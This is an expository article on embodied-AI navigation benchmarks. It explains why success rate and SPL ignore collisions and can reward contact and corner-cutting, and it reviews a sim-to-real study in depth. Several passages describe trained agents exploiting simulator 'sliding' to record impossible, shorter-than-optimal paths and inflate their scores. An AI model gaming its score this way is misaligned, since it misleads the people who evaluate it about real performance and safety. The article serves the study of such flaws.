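# Why success rate and path-length scores can mislead in embodied AI benchmarks

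## What do success rate and SPL measure?

Embodied AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with agents that have a physical or simulated body and must move around or handle objects to complete a task. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Much of the testing happens in simulated homes and offices, because simulation is fast and cheap, and collisions there cause no real damage.

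Embodied AI benchmarks mainly report two scores. Success rate (SR) is the share of attempts in which the agent meets the goal of the task. Success weighted by path length (SPL), used for navigation tasks, also accounts for how short the agent's route was. Neither score measures what the agent touched, pushed or broke on the way. A robot can scrape along a wall, knock over a lamp and still get full marks on both if it reaches its goal by a short route.

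### One episode

An episode is one test run, from a fixed start until the agent stops or runs out of steps. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in the Facebook AI Research simulator of the same name, which many later benchmarks run on. The agent is a cylinder, 0.2 m across and 1.5 m tall. The simulator puts it at a random position in a scanned building, facing a random direction, and gives it the coordinates of a goal on the same floor, but no map. At each step the agent can turn left by 10 degrees, turn right by 10 degrees, move forward by 0.25 m, or stop. The episode succeeds only if the agent chooses to stop within 0.2 m of the goal, a distance known as the success radius. After 500 actions without success, the episode ends as a failure. That limit is generous, since a near-perfect planner needs a median of 60 actions in Gibson, a dataset of scanned buildings,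 and 90 in Matterport3D, a dataset with larger buildings.

In point-goal navigation, the agent must reach given coordinates. In object-goal navigation, it is given a category, such as "chair", and must reach any object of that kind. In instruction following, also called vision-and-language navigation, the agent is given a description of a route in ordinary language and must end up where the route ends. In object manipulation, a robot, usually an arm with a gripper, picks up, moves or sorts things.

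The criterion for success varies considerably between tasks. For instruction following, Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, used the customary success radius of 3 m, fifteen times the radius in the Habitat episode. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), which studies agents that move through a building to answer questions about it, uses a radius of 1.5 m. Manipulation has no standard counterpart to SPL, so comparisons usually rely on success rate. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several robot-control models on a low-cost arm, with 20 episodes per model for each task. Success rates ranged from 70–95% for moving a pen to 0–10% for sorting objects by colour.

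Simulated navigation typically relies on a navigation mesh, the simulator's map of the floor positions that the agent's body can occupy. The mesh is made of flat convex polygons, so the agent can move in a straight line between any two points within a polygon. A search algorithm joins neighbouring polygons into a route. The mesh leaves out obstacles such as walls, sofas and table legs, along with a margin around each to allow for the width of the agent's body. The simulator uses the mesh to compute the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest walkable route between two points around fixed obstacles.

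### Why the field settled on one number

A working group of navigation researchers proposed SPL in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Work on navigation had grown quickly in the previous two years, but papers defined tasks and scored results inconsistently. The group credited agreement on tasks and scoring with dramatic progress in computer vision, and hoped for the same in navigation. Its members discussed many possible measures, including how close the agent got to the goal and how long it took, but they wanted a single number as the main basis for comparing agents. It had to capture the most pertinent aspects of performance and be simple enough to interpret. That is a sensible aim, but it makes the choice of number more important, because anything the number leaves out doesn't affect how agents rank.

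Two of the recommendations concern what counts as success. In some earlier work, an episode ended as a success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal, so an agent could succeed by chance. The group therefore asked for a special action, "DONE" (later papers mostly call it "stop"), by which the agent signals that it has finished. The evaluator then judges only the agent's position at that moment. The group also recommended measuring closeness by geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route the agent can take, because an agent on the wrong side of a wall may be half a metre from the goal in a straight line but a long way from it through the door. They proposed a default success radius of twice the width of the agent's body.

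Success rate then needs only counting:

$$SR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, and $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. SPL multiplies each success by a ratio, $r_i$, that expresses how direct the route was, and then takes the average:

$$SPL = \frac{S_1 r_1 + S_2 r_2 + \dots + S_N r_N}{N}, \qquad \text{where } r_i = \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ \ell_i)}$$

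The symbol $\ell_i$ is the shortest-path length (the geodesic distance from start to goal) in episode $i$, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent travelled. If the shortest route is 8 m and the agent travels 10 m, a successful episode scores 8/10, or 0.8. A failed episode scores 0, however good the route was. The denominator of $r_i$ is the larger of the two lengths because $p_i$ can be slightly less than $\ell_i$ when an agent stops just inside the success radius, without travelling the last few centimetres to the goal. Dividing by $p_i$ would then give a score above 1.

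Anderson and colleagues gave three examples, which are easy to check with 100 episodes:

| Successful episodes | Path travelled in each success | SR | Calculation | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | the shortest route | 0.5 | (50 × 1) / 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 of 100 | twice the shortest route | 1.0 | (100 × ½) / 100 | 0.5 |
| 50 of 100 | twice the shortest route | 0.5 | (50 × ½) / 100 | 0.25 |

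An SPL of 0.5 can therefore describe an agent that fails half the time but otherwise takes the shortest path, or one that always succeeds but travels twice the shortest distance. Papers usually report SR beside SPL, which lets readers distinguish these cases. Dividing SPL by SR gives the average ratio of the shortest path length to the distance traveled in successful episodes. In the test by Savva and colleagues on Gibson buildings, two agents each succeeded in 62% of episodes. One had no camera and had learned by trial and error from its position readings, while the other was a classical system that built a map and planned on it. The agent without a camera had an SPL of 0.42 and the map-building system had 0.51, so their average ratios were about 0.68 and 0.82.

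The working group expected an SPL of 0.5 to count as good performance in unfamiliar buildings. A year later, the Habitat paper's best agent, which had a depth sensor, reached 0.79 on the Gibson dataset.

### Contact appears in neither formula

Both scores are calculated only from $S_i$, $\ell_i$ and $p_i$. $S_i$ depends on where the agent chose to stop, $\ell_i$ depends on the building and the two endpoints, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's path. If the agent with the 8 m route had shoved a chair aside during its 10 m journey, its path would still be 10 m long and its score would still be 0.8. Contact can lower the score only indirectly, for instance by throwing the agent off course or delaying it until the step limit.

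In the Habitat results on Gibson, the agent without a camera and a version with a colour camera scored similarly, with success rates of 62% and 64% and SPLs of 0.42 and 0.46. But the agent without a camera, which found its way by hugging walls, had far more collisions on average during successful episodes than any of the others. Savva and colleagues plotted these collisions in the supplement, while the main results table lists SPL and success but not collisions.

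The training reward did not penalize collisions either. Savva and colleagues rewarded their learning agents for reducing the geodesic distance to the goal, added a bonus of 10 for reaching it and subtracted 0.01 at every step to discourage delay. An agent that collided with something lost only the progress it failed to make, so it had no direct incentive to avoid contact. The headline scores did not show whether the agents had avoided it.

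Anderson and colleagues, the working group that recommended SPL as the primary measure, also encouraged researchers to report auxiliary measures and suggested six. Most of these concern success and distance, such as how far from the goal the agent ended up. One is the time and energy the movement takes, and the fifth is the "number of infractions (e.g., contact with obstacles)". Because the auxiliary measures were optional, a benchmark could follow the primary recommendation without counting collisions.

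The standard scores for instruction following leave out collisions, which Pham and colleagues trace to how the task began. Early agents jumped between predefined viewpoints in a building, along connections known to be passable, so they could not collide with anything. Later benchmarks let agents move through continuous space in small steps, which made collisions possible, but the standard scores still measured only arrival and route.

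### The known flaws of SPL, and one repair

Two years after the first working group, a second one set out how to evaluate object-goal navigation. Its paper, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020), gives four conditions for success. The agent must choose to stop, stand somewhere its body can fit, be near the object (within 1 m, as a starting value), and either have the object in view or be able to see it from that spot by turning the camera. All four conditions apply to the end of the run. SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest route to the nearest object of the right kind, so an agent that starts beside one chair and stops at a distant one succeeds but gets a low SPL.

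The group also listed problems with SPL that specialists knew about but others might not. Every failure scores 0, so an agent that covers 30 m and stops just outside the success radius gets the same score as one that never moves. This all-or-nothing rule also makes the score noisy. An agent with imprecise motors might follow almost the same good route every time but stop sometimes just inside the radius and sometimes just outside. Its score would then jump between 0 and nearly 1, and it would take a great many episodes to estimate the average accurately.

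SPL does not penalize turning, since a robot that spins on the spot adds nothing to its path length. An agent could look all the way round before every move without lowering its score. SPL scores also cannot be compared between datasets whose routes differ much in length. A 2 m detour lowers an episode's score to 0.67 on a 4 m route, but only to 0.91 on a 20 m route.

Collisions are not on the list, but the same paper discusses them later, under simulator settings. Agents had learned to exploit sliding along obstacles, so the organisers of the 2020 Habitat challenge switched to blocking, which stops an agent on contact. Batra and colleagues thus treated contact as a matter of realistic physics and left the score unchanged. Collisions may hinder an agent more under blocking, but the score still does not count them. They regarded a new navigation metric as a separate project, and recommended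 that any successor to SPL also replace it for object-goal navigation.

One proposed successor arrived the following year. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, started from the way robots move. The usual simulated agent has "point-turn" motion: it must halt, pivot and then drive straight. Many real wheeled robots can also steer while they drive, and a smooth curve round a corner is often quicker than a halt and a pivot, though slightly longer. Under SPL the robot that takes the curve loses points for it. The proposed score, SCT, puts times where SPL has lengths. For one episode it is

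$$SCT = S\,\frac{T}{\max(C,\ T)}$$

where $S$ is again 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the time that the agent took, and $T$ is the shortest time in which a robot with the given dynamics could reach the goal around the obstacles. Finding $T$ is harder than finding a shortest path, because a navigation mesh holds no information about how fast a robot can turn. Yokoyama and colleagues wrote a planner that samples many positions in the free space, links them by pivots and arcs that the robot can execute without hitting anything, and keeps the fastest chain that it finds.

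They then compared agents with identical top speeds. On the episodes that every agent completed, the agents that could steer while driving had an SCT above 88 out of 100, against about 72 for the point-turn agents. The order reversed on SPL, with about 90 for the steering agents and 95 for the point-turn agents. A test on a real robot in an apartment had similar results. The steering agent took 48 seconds on average over a 7.0 m path, and the point-turn agent took 74 seconds over 6.8 m. The steering agent was well ahead on SCT, 57 to 37, but slightly behind on SPL, 89 to 91. That test had only twelve runs, and the two-point SPL difference is well within their spread, so the evidence comes mainly from the simulated episodes, where the effect is large.

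SCT also accounts for turning in place, since pausing and pivoting take time, but it does not penalize collisions directly. The ideal time $T$ is for a collision-free route, while $C$ is only the agent's elapsed time, so clipping a door frame without slowing down does not lower the score. Success weighted by number of actions, an older, related metric, has the same limitation. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate towards sounds in dark industrial spaces, reports it alongside SR and SPL. The metric counts turns that add no distance, but it counts a push against a shelf as one action, the same as a clean step forward.

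### Still the standard in 2026

Researchers still use the two older scores, success rate (SR) and SPL. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls SPL "a key metric" and charts progress in instruction following by SR and SPL. The first learned system, in 2018, succeeded in about 20% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings, and the best methods now exceed 85% in idealised simulation. The survey defines nine metrics. Besides SR and SPL, they cover the remaining distance to the goal, the length of the path, whether the agent ever passed close to the goal, how well its path matched a reference route, and whether it identified the right object. None of the nine counts contact with obstacles. Yet when Wang and colleagues ran current methods on a physical robot, they concluded, among other things, that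 the methods are not robust enough in obstacle avoidance and safety.

Other work from 2026 has kept the convention. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), which presents a new system for object-goal navigation, names SR and SPL as the task's standard metrics. *Beyond Isolation* (2026), a benchmark that brings several navigation tasks together, lists SR under completion and SPL under efficiency. *NavVerse* (2026), in which simulated robots travel from indoors to outdoors, also includes a collision rate and a measure of how much clearance the robot keeps. These are separate from SPL, so a robot that hits a wall raises its collision rate, but its SPL still depends only on whether it arrived and how far it travelled.

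## How can SPL favour a path that collides?

Neither success rate nor SPL measures contact, but SPL can reward it. Scuffing a door frame lowers a robot's success rate only if it stops the robot from completing the task, for example by leaving it stuck. SPL also gives credit for a short route, so when touching an obstacle shortens the route, a robot that makes contact can score higher than one that goes round it.

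### The break-even point

Take an episode with a shortest-path length of $L$, and suppose that the robot can cover that distance only by brushing against something on the way. A route that keeps clear is longer by $d$. To keep the sum simple, assume that the clear route always succeeds. Its score is then $L/(L+d)$. The contact route scores 1 when it succeeds, but the contact causes failure with probability $q$, so its average score is $1-q$. The contact route comes out ahead when

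$$1-q > \frac{L}{L+d}, \qquad \text{that is, when } q < \frac{d}{L+d}$$

In a hypothetical case where $L$ is 10 m and the detour adds 1 m, the clear route has an SPL of 10/11, or 0.909. The contact route therefore has a higher SPL as long as contact ruins fewer than 9.1% of runs. If contact ruined 5% of runs, the contact route would have a higher SPL than the clear route (0.95 against 0.91) despite a lower SR (95% against 100%).

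The threshold depends on how long the detour is compared with the route:

| Shortest path | Extra length of the clear route | SPL of the clear route | Contact pays if it ruins fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.25 m | 0.976 | 2.4% of runs |
| 10 m | 1 m | 0.909 | 9.1% of runs |
| 5 m | 1 m | 0.833 | 16.7% of runs |
| 10 m | 5 m | 0.667 | 33.3% of runs |

Clear routes can fail too. The contact route then gets the higher SPL on average if the ratio of its success rate to the clear route's is greater than $L/(L+d)$. In the 10 m example, it has to succeed more than 91% as often as the clear route.

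The incentive matters most when researchers train agents on the score as well as reporting it. *Navigation with RF Cues* (2026), on robots that navigate by radio signals, defines the task as maximising expected SPL. *ADAPT* multiplies the bonus for a successful episode by that episode's SPL. In the example above, an agent that touches something and saves the metre would keep the whole bonus, while an agent that goes round would lose 9.1% of it. The rest of the reward is a small penalty for every step and a term for progress towards the goal, with no separate penalty for contact.

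### Cutting corners

The shortest path runs as close to obstacles as the simulated body allows, because the shortest way round a corner follows the edge of the navigation mesh. Following this line exactly would avoid contact, but an agent that moves 25 cm at a time and turns in fixed steps cannot do so, and a small error towards the obstacle causes a collision.

Keeping further from a corner lengthens the path. On a smooth route round a corner, the extra length is roughly the extra clearance multiplied by the angle of the turn in radians. A right angle is about 1.57 radians, so 10 cm of extra clearance adds about 16 cm per right-angled turn. Three such turns on a 10 m route add 47 cm and lower the score to 0.955. Grazing the corners therefore gives a higher average score if it makes fewer than 4.5% of runs fail. This incentive is small, but it applies to almost any route with corners.

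The incentive grows when the reference path assumes a body narrower than the robot's. Kadian, Truong and colleagues compared navigation agents in a real room with the same agents in a simulated copy of it in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). The usual Habitat agent had a radius of 0.1 m, but their robot, a small wheeled platform called LoCoBot, had a radius of 0.175 m, so they widened the simulated body to match. If they had kept the narrower body, the reference path would have passed 7.5 cm too close to every corner for the robot to follow it without contact.

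Wall-hugging is still not a good strategy in itself, because an agent gains from cutting corners only if its route is already good. Kadian and colleagues also wrote a program that had a complete map, headed straight for the goal and followed any wall it met, taking the shorter way along it. By design it never collided or got stuck. Its SPL was still only 0.46 on the Gibson validation episodes, against 0.59 for a learned agent with a depth sensor. On episodes longer than 10 m it scored 0.05, against 0.23 for the learned agent.

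### How sliding shortens the measured path

Sliding offers a larger saving because it affects how the simulator measures the path. When an agent steps forward into a wall, its target point lies outside the navigation mesh. Pham and colleagues explain that the sliding setting projects that point back onto the mesh, so the agent ends up further along the wall. Under blocking, the simulator rejects the step. Habitat controls this with a single true-or-false option, listed as "allow_sliding" in AI Habitat's *SimulatorConfiguration*.

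Sliding distorts the measured path length at corners but not along a flat wall. If the agent steps 25 cm forward at an angle of 30 degrees to a flat wall, it moves about 22 cm along the surface, and the simulator adds 22 cm to its path. Now suppose that in one step the agent slides 12 cm along one side of a pillar, rounds a right-angled corner and slides 12 cm along the next side. It has travelled 24 cm, but the simulator adds only 17 cm, the length of a straight line through the pillar between the agent's positions before and after the step.

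Kadian and colleagues found that trained agents had learned to use this. The agent presses against an obstacle, steps forward and comes out on the other side of a corner, so its path effectively goes through the wall. Repeated often enough, the trick produces what they call "better than optimal" paths, which are shorter than any route a physical body could take. They regard it partly as a sign that the training worked, since the agents were maximising the quantity they had been given. The trick did not work on a real robot, because a real robot stops when it bumps into something.

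Like Habitat, the simulators MINOS and DeepMind Lab enabled sliding by default, and it was common in simulators built on physics engines, including Gibson and AI2-THOR. Kadian and colleagues explain that sliding gives smooth control when a person is steering. A video game player who catches a door frame would rather slide past it than stop.

To see how much sliding contributed, they tested nine agents in Gibson buildings with the setting on and then off. All nine had a higher SPL with sliding on:

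| Agents | SPL with sliding on | SPL with sliding off | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.56–0.66 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.27 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.54–0.78 | 0.36–0.59 | 0.17 |

We would expect the larger drop in the first row if those agents had learned to rely on sliding. However, the six agents had trained with simulated motor noise and the three had not, so the gap between the rows may have more than one cause. Sliding also affects the score in two ways, by shortening the measured path and by letting agents finish runs in which they would otherwise get stuck. The averages do not separate these effects, but the second is probably larger, because losing one success lowers the average as much as adding a few centimetres at a great many corners.

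Any score that joins recorded positions with straight lines can undercount distance in this way, even when the agent touches nothing. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks in the video game Minecraft, estimates the agent's path from positions sampled about once a second, and acknowledges that this may miss movement between samples. If an agent rounds a corner between two samples, it is scored as if it had moved in a straight line. The reference path is also approximate, because the search that finds it uses a simplified model of what the player can walk through. SPL is therefore the ratio of two estimates, and an error in either can make a route look more direct than it was.

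### Pushing objects out of the way

Movable objects make SPL's reference path misleading. In interactive navigation, objects lie in the robot's way and it may push them aside with its base. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents* (Yokoyama, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry that won the interactive navigation track of the 2021 iGibson Challenge. In the paper's tests, household objects stood every half metre along the shortest obstacle-free path from start to goal. A robot that pushes through them stays on the shortest path and can score 1, while one that leaves them alone has to travel further and so scores less than 1.

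The length of the detour depends on the room. In an open corridor 8 m long, moving 30 cm to one side at the start and back again at the end, each over a distance of 1 m, adds only 9 cm. The score falls from 1 to 0.989, so the robot has little reason to push. If the objects fill a doorway and the only other route is 4 m longer, the score falls to 0.67, and pushing gives a higher average score unless it makes at least a third of the runs fail.

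Pushing is part of this task, so some of the movement is intended. The benchmark therefore also scores how much the robot displaced and how hard it pushed.

Agents do not always respond to the incentive, though. Yokoyama and colleagues trained agents in a simulator where the furniture could not move, and the agents learned to go round the larger pieces. They still went round them in the test, where they could have pushed them. What the simulator allows in training affects both an agent's behaviour and its later score.

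### Bumps that add no distance

A blocked step leaves SPL unchanged. Wang and colleagues give the usual definition of path length as the sum of the distances between successive positions, so a step in which the agent walks into a sofa and doesn't move adds 0. An agent can press against the sofa twenty times, turn away and finish with the same SPL as one that never touched it.

Collisions do use up steps, and an agent that runs out of steps scores 0. Pham and colleagues recorded an extreme case in which CMA, one of two instruction-following agents from 2020 in their test, averaged 300 collision steps per episode under blocking, out of a maximum of 500. It ran out of time in 63% of its episodes. Its SPL was only 11.5 out of 100, but the score fell because the agent failed to arrive. An episode in which it broke free and reached the goal with one step to spare would have lost no points for the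 earlier collisions.

### What the cap prevents

The cap of 1 on each episode's score limits how much agents can gain from impossible shortcuts, but may not remove the gain entirely. If the shortest path is 10 m and an agent's measured path is 9.5 m, its score is 10/10, the same as for a perfect route.

The cap stops an agent from gaining by a shortcut only if the rest of its path is already optimal. Suppose the shortest path is 10 m, and an agent wanders 0.5 m out of its way in one room, then saves 0.5 m in the next by sliding through a corner. The impossible shortcut offsets the detour, so the measured path is 10 m and the agent scores 1. Without the shortcut, it would have scored 10/10.5, or 0.952. Most agents wander at least a little, so most can gain from such a shortcut. The cap does prevent a saving in one episode from making up for a detour in another, because it applies to each episode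 before the scores are averaged.

The cap also hides impossible routes, because they score 1, just as perfect routes do. Anderson and colleagues suggested extra measures, including the distribution of path ratios across episodes, but they defined the ratio with the same cap. Dividing the path travelled by the shortest path, without a cap, would reveal more. In point-goal navigation, where the agent must stop within 20 cm of the goal, if the shortest path is 10 m and the path travelled measures 9 m, the agent must have gone through something or the measurement must have missed some movement.

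The same check is harder in instruction following because the success radius is 3 m. An agent can stop well short of the goal and still succeed, which shortens its path without a collision. This also weakens the incentive to make contact. If the agent on the clear 11 m route stops 1 m early, it has travelled 10 m and scores 1, so brushing against the obstacle would not raise its score.

### When contact stops paying

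If contact ends the episode as a failure, $q$ is 1 and the contact route scores 0, however short it is. In social navigation, Yokoyama and colleagues fail any episode in which the robot comes within 0.3 m of a pedestrian. But this rule covers only pedestrians and doesn't account for their comfort. A robot that passes someone at 0.31 m on a direct route still scores higher than one that takes a longer route to keep farther away.

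Kadian and colleagues used a looser rule, which limited each episode to 40 collisions to protect the robot from damage. This prevents endless pushing, but SPL still does not penalise the first 40 collisions.

Another option is to penalise contact during training, though the effect depends on the size of the penalty. Yokoyama and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for success and deducted 0.002 for every step, plus 0.02 for each step with a collision. Their agents acted ten times a second and moved at up to 0.5 m/s, so a 1 m detour took at least 20 steps and led to a deduction of at least 0.04, the same as the penalty for two collision steps. The reward for progress is the same on both routes because both end at the goal. Ignoring that training gives less weight to later rewards, a long scrape would therefore reduce the total reward more than the detour would, but a single knock would reduce it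 less.

*Wanderland* (2025), a simulator built to match the geometry of real places, penalises agents in training when they get stuck or ignore obstacles and leave the navigable area, and may also end the episode early. But its evaluation uses standard SPL, so the penalty can make an agent more careful without making care count in comparisons between agents.

Blocking penalises contact without forbidding it. Pham and colleagues ran six agents on the same episodes under both sliding and blocking. Of the runs that had succeeded with contact under sliding, between 44% and 91% failed under blocking, depending on the agent. This is far above the 9.1% in the example. Contact cannot account for every failure, because 11–42% of the runs that had succeeded without contact failed too. Even so, the lowest failure rate for runs with contact is higher than the highest for runs without it. For these agents,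 most short detours would have been worth taking under blocking. An agent trained to brush past obstacles without getting stuck might do better, and the incentive to collide would then return.

The remaining option is to change the reference path. If the evaluator calculates it with a safety margin around every obstacle, it becomes 11 m long in the example. The clear route then scores 11/11, and the 10 m contact route also scores 1 because of the cap. The two routes tie if contact never causes failure. If it sometimes does, the clear route scores higher on average.

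A margin in the reference path weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If both agents wander an extra 0.5 m elsewhere, the clear route scores 11/11.5, or 0.957, while the contact route is 10.5 m long and still scores 1. The margin also doesn't account for objects that the evaluator left off the map.

### Is SPL a measure of safety?

Some researchers treat SPL as evidence about safety. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) survey the safety of models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. They list SPL alongside collision rate among the "behavioral safety metrics", reasoning that inefficient paths may accompany unsafe behaviour and that leaving the best route often points to a navigation failure that affects safety. They add that SPL was not designed for this purpose, and they give no figure for the strength of the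 connection.

The argument is reasonable for agents that are lost, because the same poor navigation can both lower SPL and lead to collisions. A robot that circles a room, doubles back or repeatedly misjudges a doorway is likely to have a low SPL, and it has more chances to hit something. Pham and colleagues provide some support for this with their finding that, under sliding, at least 58% of each agent's collision steps fell in failed episodes, which score 0.

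Their experiment with a collision guard shows how much the effect of avoiding collisions on SPL depends on the simulator setting. The guard is a program that uses the depth cameras to prevent forward steps likely to cause a collision and steer the agent away. Under blocking, it removed 62–98% of collision steps on the R2R-CE benchmark, and SPL rose by 6.4 to 26.2 points out of 100. Most of the gain came from agents that no longer got stuck, so more runs reached the goal. Under sliding, where contact seldom stops an agent, the guard again removed most collision steps, but SPL hardly changed.

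Li and colleagues' view therefore holds best when contact often causes failure, or when the agents differ widely in how well they find their way. It fails when two successful runs are compared and one is longer because the robot was careful. An SPL of 0.909 could come from a robot that took a wrong turn, or from one that went a metre out of its way to avoid a child's toys. The score should be lower only for the wrong turn. Only a separate record of contact can distinguish the two, and Li and colleagues do list collision rate as its own measure, though they warn that it counts a light touch and a hard impact alike.

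## Did agents that slid along walls in simulation work on a real robot?

In a laboratory test, three agents that had trained with sliding on did about as well on a real robot as six that had trained with it off. However, simulated tests with sliding on were poor predictors of which of the nine agents would do best on the robot. Kadian and colleagues reported both results in a study first released in 2019 and published in 2020.

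### One room, real and simulated

Kadian and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that beats another in simulation will also beat it on a robot. They think a simulator is useful if it predicts which agents do better, even if it isn't a perfect replica of the world.

They therefore tested the same agents in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. The room measured 6.5 by 10 m, and they arranged tall cardboard boxes in three layouts, from easy to hard. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scan into Habitat. They did the real runs with their small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot.

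Scoring a real run requires knowing where the robot is. Estimates from its wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 cm on average, twice the success radius of 20 cm. Kadian and colleagues replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner, which cut the error to about 7 cm. They used tall cardboard boxes because the laser and the camera, which sat about half a metre apart in height, could both detect them easily, whereas a table or chair has only thin legs at the laser's level.

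The nine agents combined three kinds of visual input with three kinds of training. The inputs were colour images, depth measured by a camera, and depth that a separate program estimated from colour images. For each input, one agent trained with sliding on and no motor noise. The other two trained with sliding off and simulated motor noise modelled on measurements of the robot, one at full strength and one at half strength. All nine trained in scans of buildings from the Gibson dataset, so none had seen the test room.

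Each agent drove five routes in each of the three layouts, three times per route. That made 405 runs on the robot and 405 matching runs in simulation. Each robot run took about six minutes, so the robot runs took 40.5 hours, with a person watching throughout. The simulated runs took under a minute in total.

### How well simulation predicted the robot's scores

To measure the agreement, Kadian and colleagues defined the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). Each agent is a point on a graph, with its score in simulation on one axis and its score on the robot on the other. The SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation of those points:

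$$SRCC = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is agent $i$'s average score in simulation, $y_i$ is its average score on the robot, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all agents. A value of 1 means the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means the simulated scores have no linear relationship with the real ones. The SRCC does not measure how accurate the simulated scores are. If a simulator overstated every agent's SPL by 0.2, the SRCC would still be 1, because the differences between agents would be unchanged.

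They also counted rank reversals among the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents. In a rank reversal, the agent that ranks higher in simulation ranks lower on the robot.

| Simulated test | SRCC for success rate | SRCC for SPL | Rank reversals by SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on, as in the 2019 Habitat challenge | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

Both rows use the same agents and robot runs, and neither simulated test included motor noise, so the improvement comes from changing how the simulator handled collisions during the test.

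With sliding on, success rate was the less informative of the two scores because eight of the nine agents succeeded in nearly every simulated run. On the robot, their success rates varied widely. An agent that drove into a box in simulation could slide around it and still reach its goal, but the real robot's bump sensors made it stop.

SPL predicted the robot's results better because it still varied between agents, but it ranked some of them in the wrong order. Among the agents trained with sliding, the one using estimated depth scored 0.80 in the simulated room and the one using measured depth scored 0.70. On the robot, they scored 0.58 and 0.64 respectively. When sliding was turned off in simulation, they scored 0.44 and 0.63, which matched the robot's order but with a much larger gap.

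Averaged over all nine agents, SPL was 0.57 on the robot, 0.67 in simulation with sliding on, and 0.52 in simulation with sliding off. The simulator therefore overestimated SPL on the robot by about 0.10 with sliding on and underestimated it by about 0.05 with sliding off.

The measured-depth agent trained with full motor noise came first on the robot and in both simulated tests. Its lead in simulation was only 0.01 with sliding on, compared with 0.06 with sliding off.

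### Did the sliding agents "fail disastrously"?

Kadian and colleagues wrote that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Their own robot scores make this hard to accept as a description of the agents they tested:

| Visual input | SPL on the robot, trained with sliding | Trained without sliding, half noise | Trained without sliding, full noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured depth | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
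| Estimated depth | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour images | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

With either kind of depth input, the agent trained with sliding ranked between the two trained without it. With colour images, it clearly beat both. An SPL of 0.61 is respectable, and none of the three agents trained with sliding ranks near the bottom of the table.

The evidence for the claim comes mainly from simulated Gibson buildings, which are larger and more cluttered than the test room. There, the measured-depth agent trained with sliding scored 0.66 with sliding on and 0.35 with it off. Its counterparts trained without sliding scored higher with sliding off, at 0.59 and 0.53. In the simulated copy of the test room, the agent trained with sliding fell only from 0.70 to 0.63 when sliding was turned off. That room contains boxes but has no doorways or corridors to get stuck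 in. Agents that depend on sliding might do much worse on a robot in a furnished home, but Kadian and colleagues did not run the robot in one.

Even in the Gibson buildings, the disadvantage of training with sliding depended on the agent's input. The colour agent trained with sliding scored 0.36 in the blocked test, the same as one colour agent trained without sliding and 0.07 below the other.

The claim is more convincing if it is only about sliding along walls, which cannot work on a real robot. But an agent that learned to slide has also learned a lot about navigating, and it may recover after bumping into something.

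The difference in motor noise also complicates the comparison. Among the agents trained without sliding, increasing the noise from half to full raised SPL on the robot by 0.11 to 0.15, depending on the input. To separate the effects of noise and sliding, Kadian and colleagues would have needed agents trained with both or with neither.

A good SPL on the robot also doesn't show that the agents avoided collisions, because the rules allowed up to 40 per episode.

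### How much can nine agents in one room show?

Each agent's robot score is an average of 45 runs. SPL lies between 0 and 1 in each episode, so the standard error is at most about 0.075 if the runs are independent. The colour agent trained with sliding scored 0.61. Its lead over the weaker of its two rivals, which scored 0.33, is well outside that uncertainty, but its lead over the other, which scored 0.44, is less secure. The runs are not fully independent, since each agent drove the same 15 routes three times.

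Nine agents are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With nine points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.18, and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844. These intervals overlap, but requiring them not to overlap is a stricter test than necessary because both correlations use the same robot scores. The nine agents share a network design and a training method, so the results might differ for other kinds of agents.

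The higher figures may also be inflated. Kadian and colleagues searched 22 combinations of settings (sliding on or off, with motor noise at eleven levels from none to full) and picked the one with the highest SRCC. They then reported its SRCC on the same nine agents and robot runs they had used to pick it. Choosing the best of many options on one set of data usually overstates how well that option performs, so a fair test would need new agents or a new room.

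Apart from the search result, there is a physical reason to expect blocking to predict better, since the real robot stops when it hits something. The search also found that tests without motor noise predicted the robot best, but this finding lacks physical support because no real robot moves perfectly. Kadian and colleagues took this as a sign that their noise model might not match reality.

Scan quality also mattered. Deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the simulated room lowered the SRCC by 23%. A benchmark that turns sliding off but uses rough scans could still predict real performance poorly.

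Kadian and colleagues considered the room complex enough to estimate how well simulation predicts reality, but said it should not be used to measure how well agents navigate. That caution also applies to the good scores of the agents trained with sliding. The study gives fairly strong grounds for turning sliding off in tests, but much weaker evidence about how training with sliding affects a robot.

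### The 2020 challenge turns sliding off

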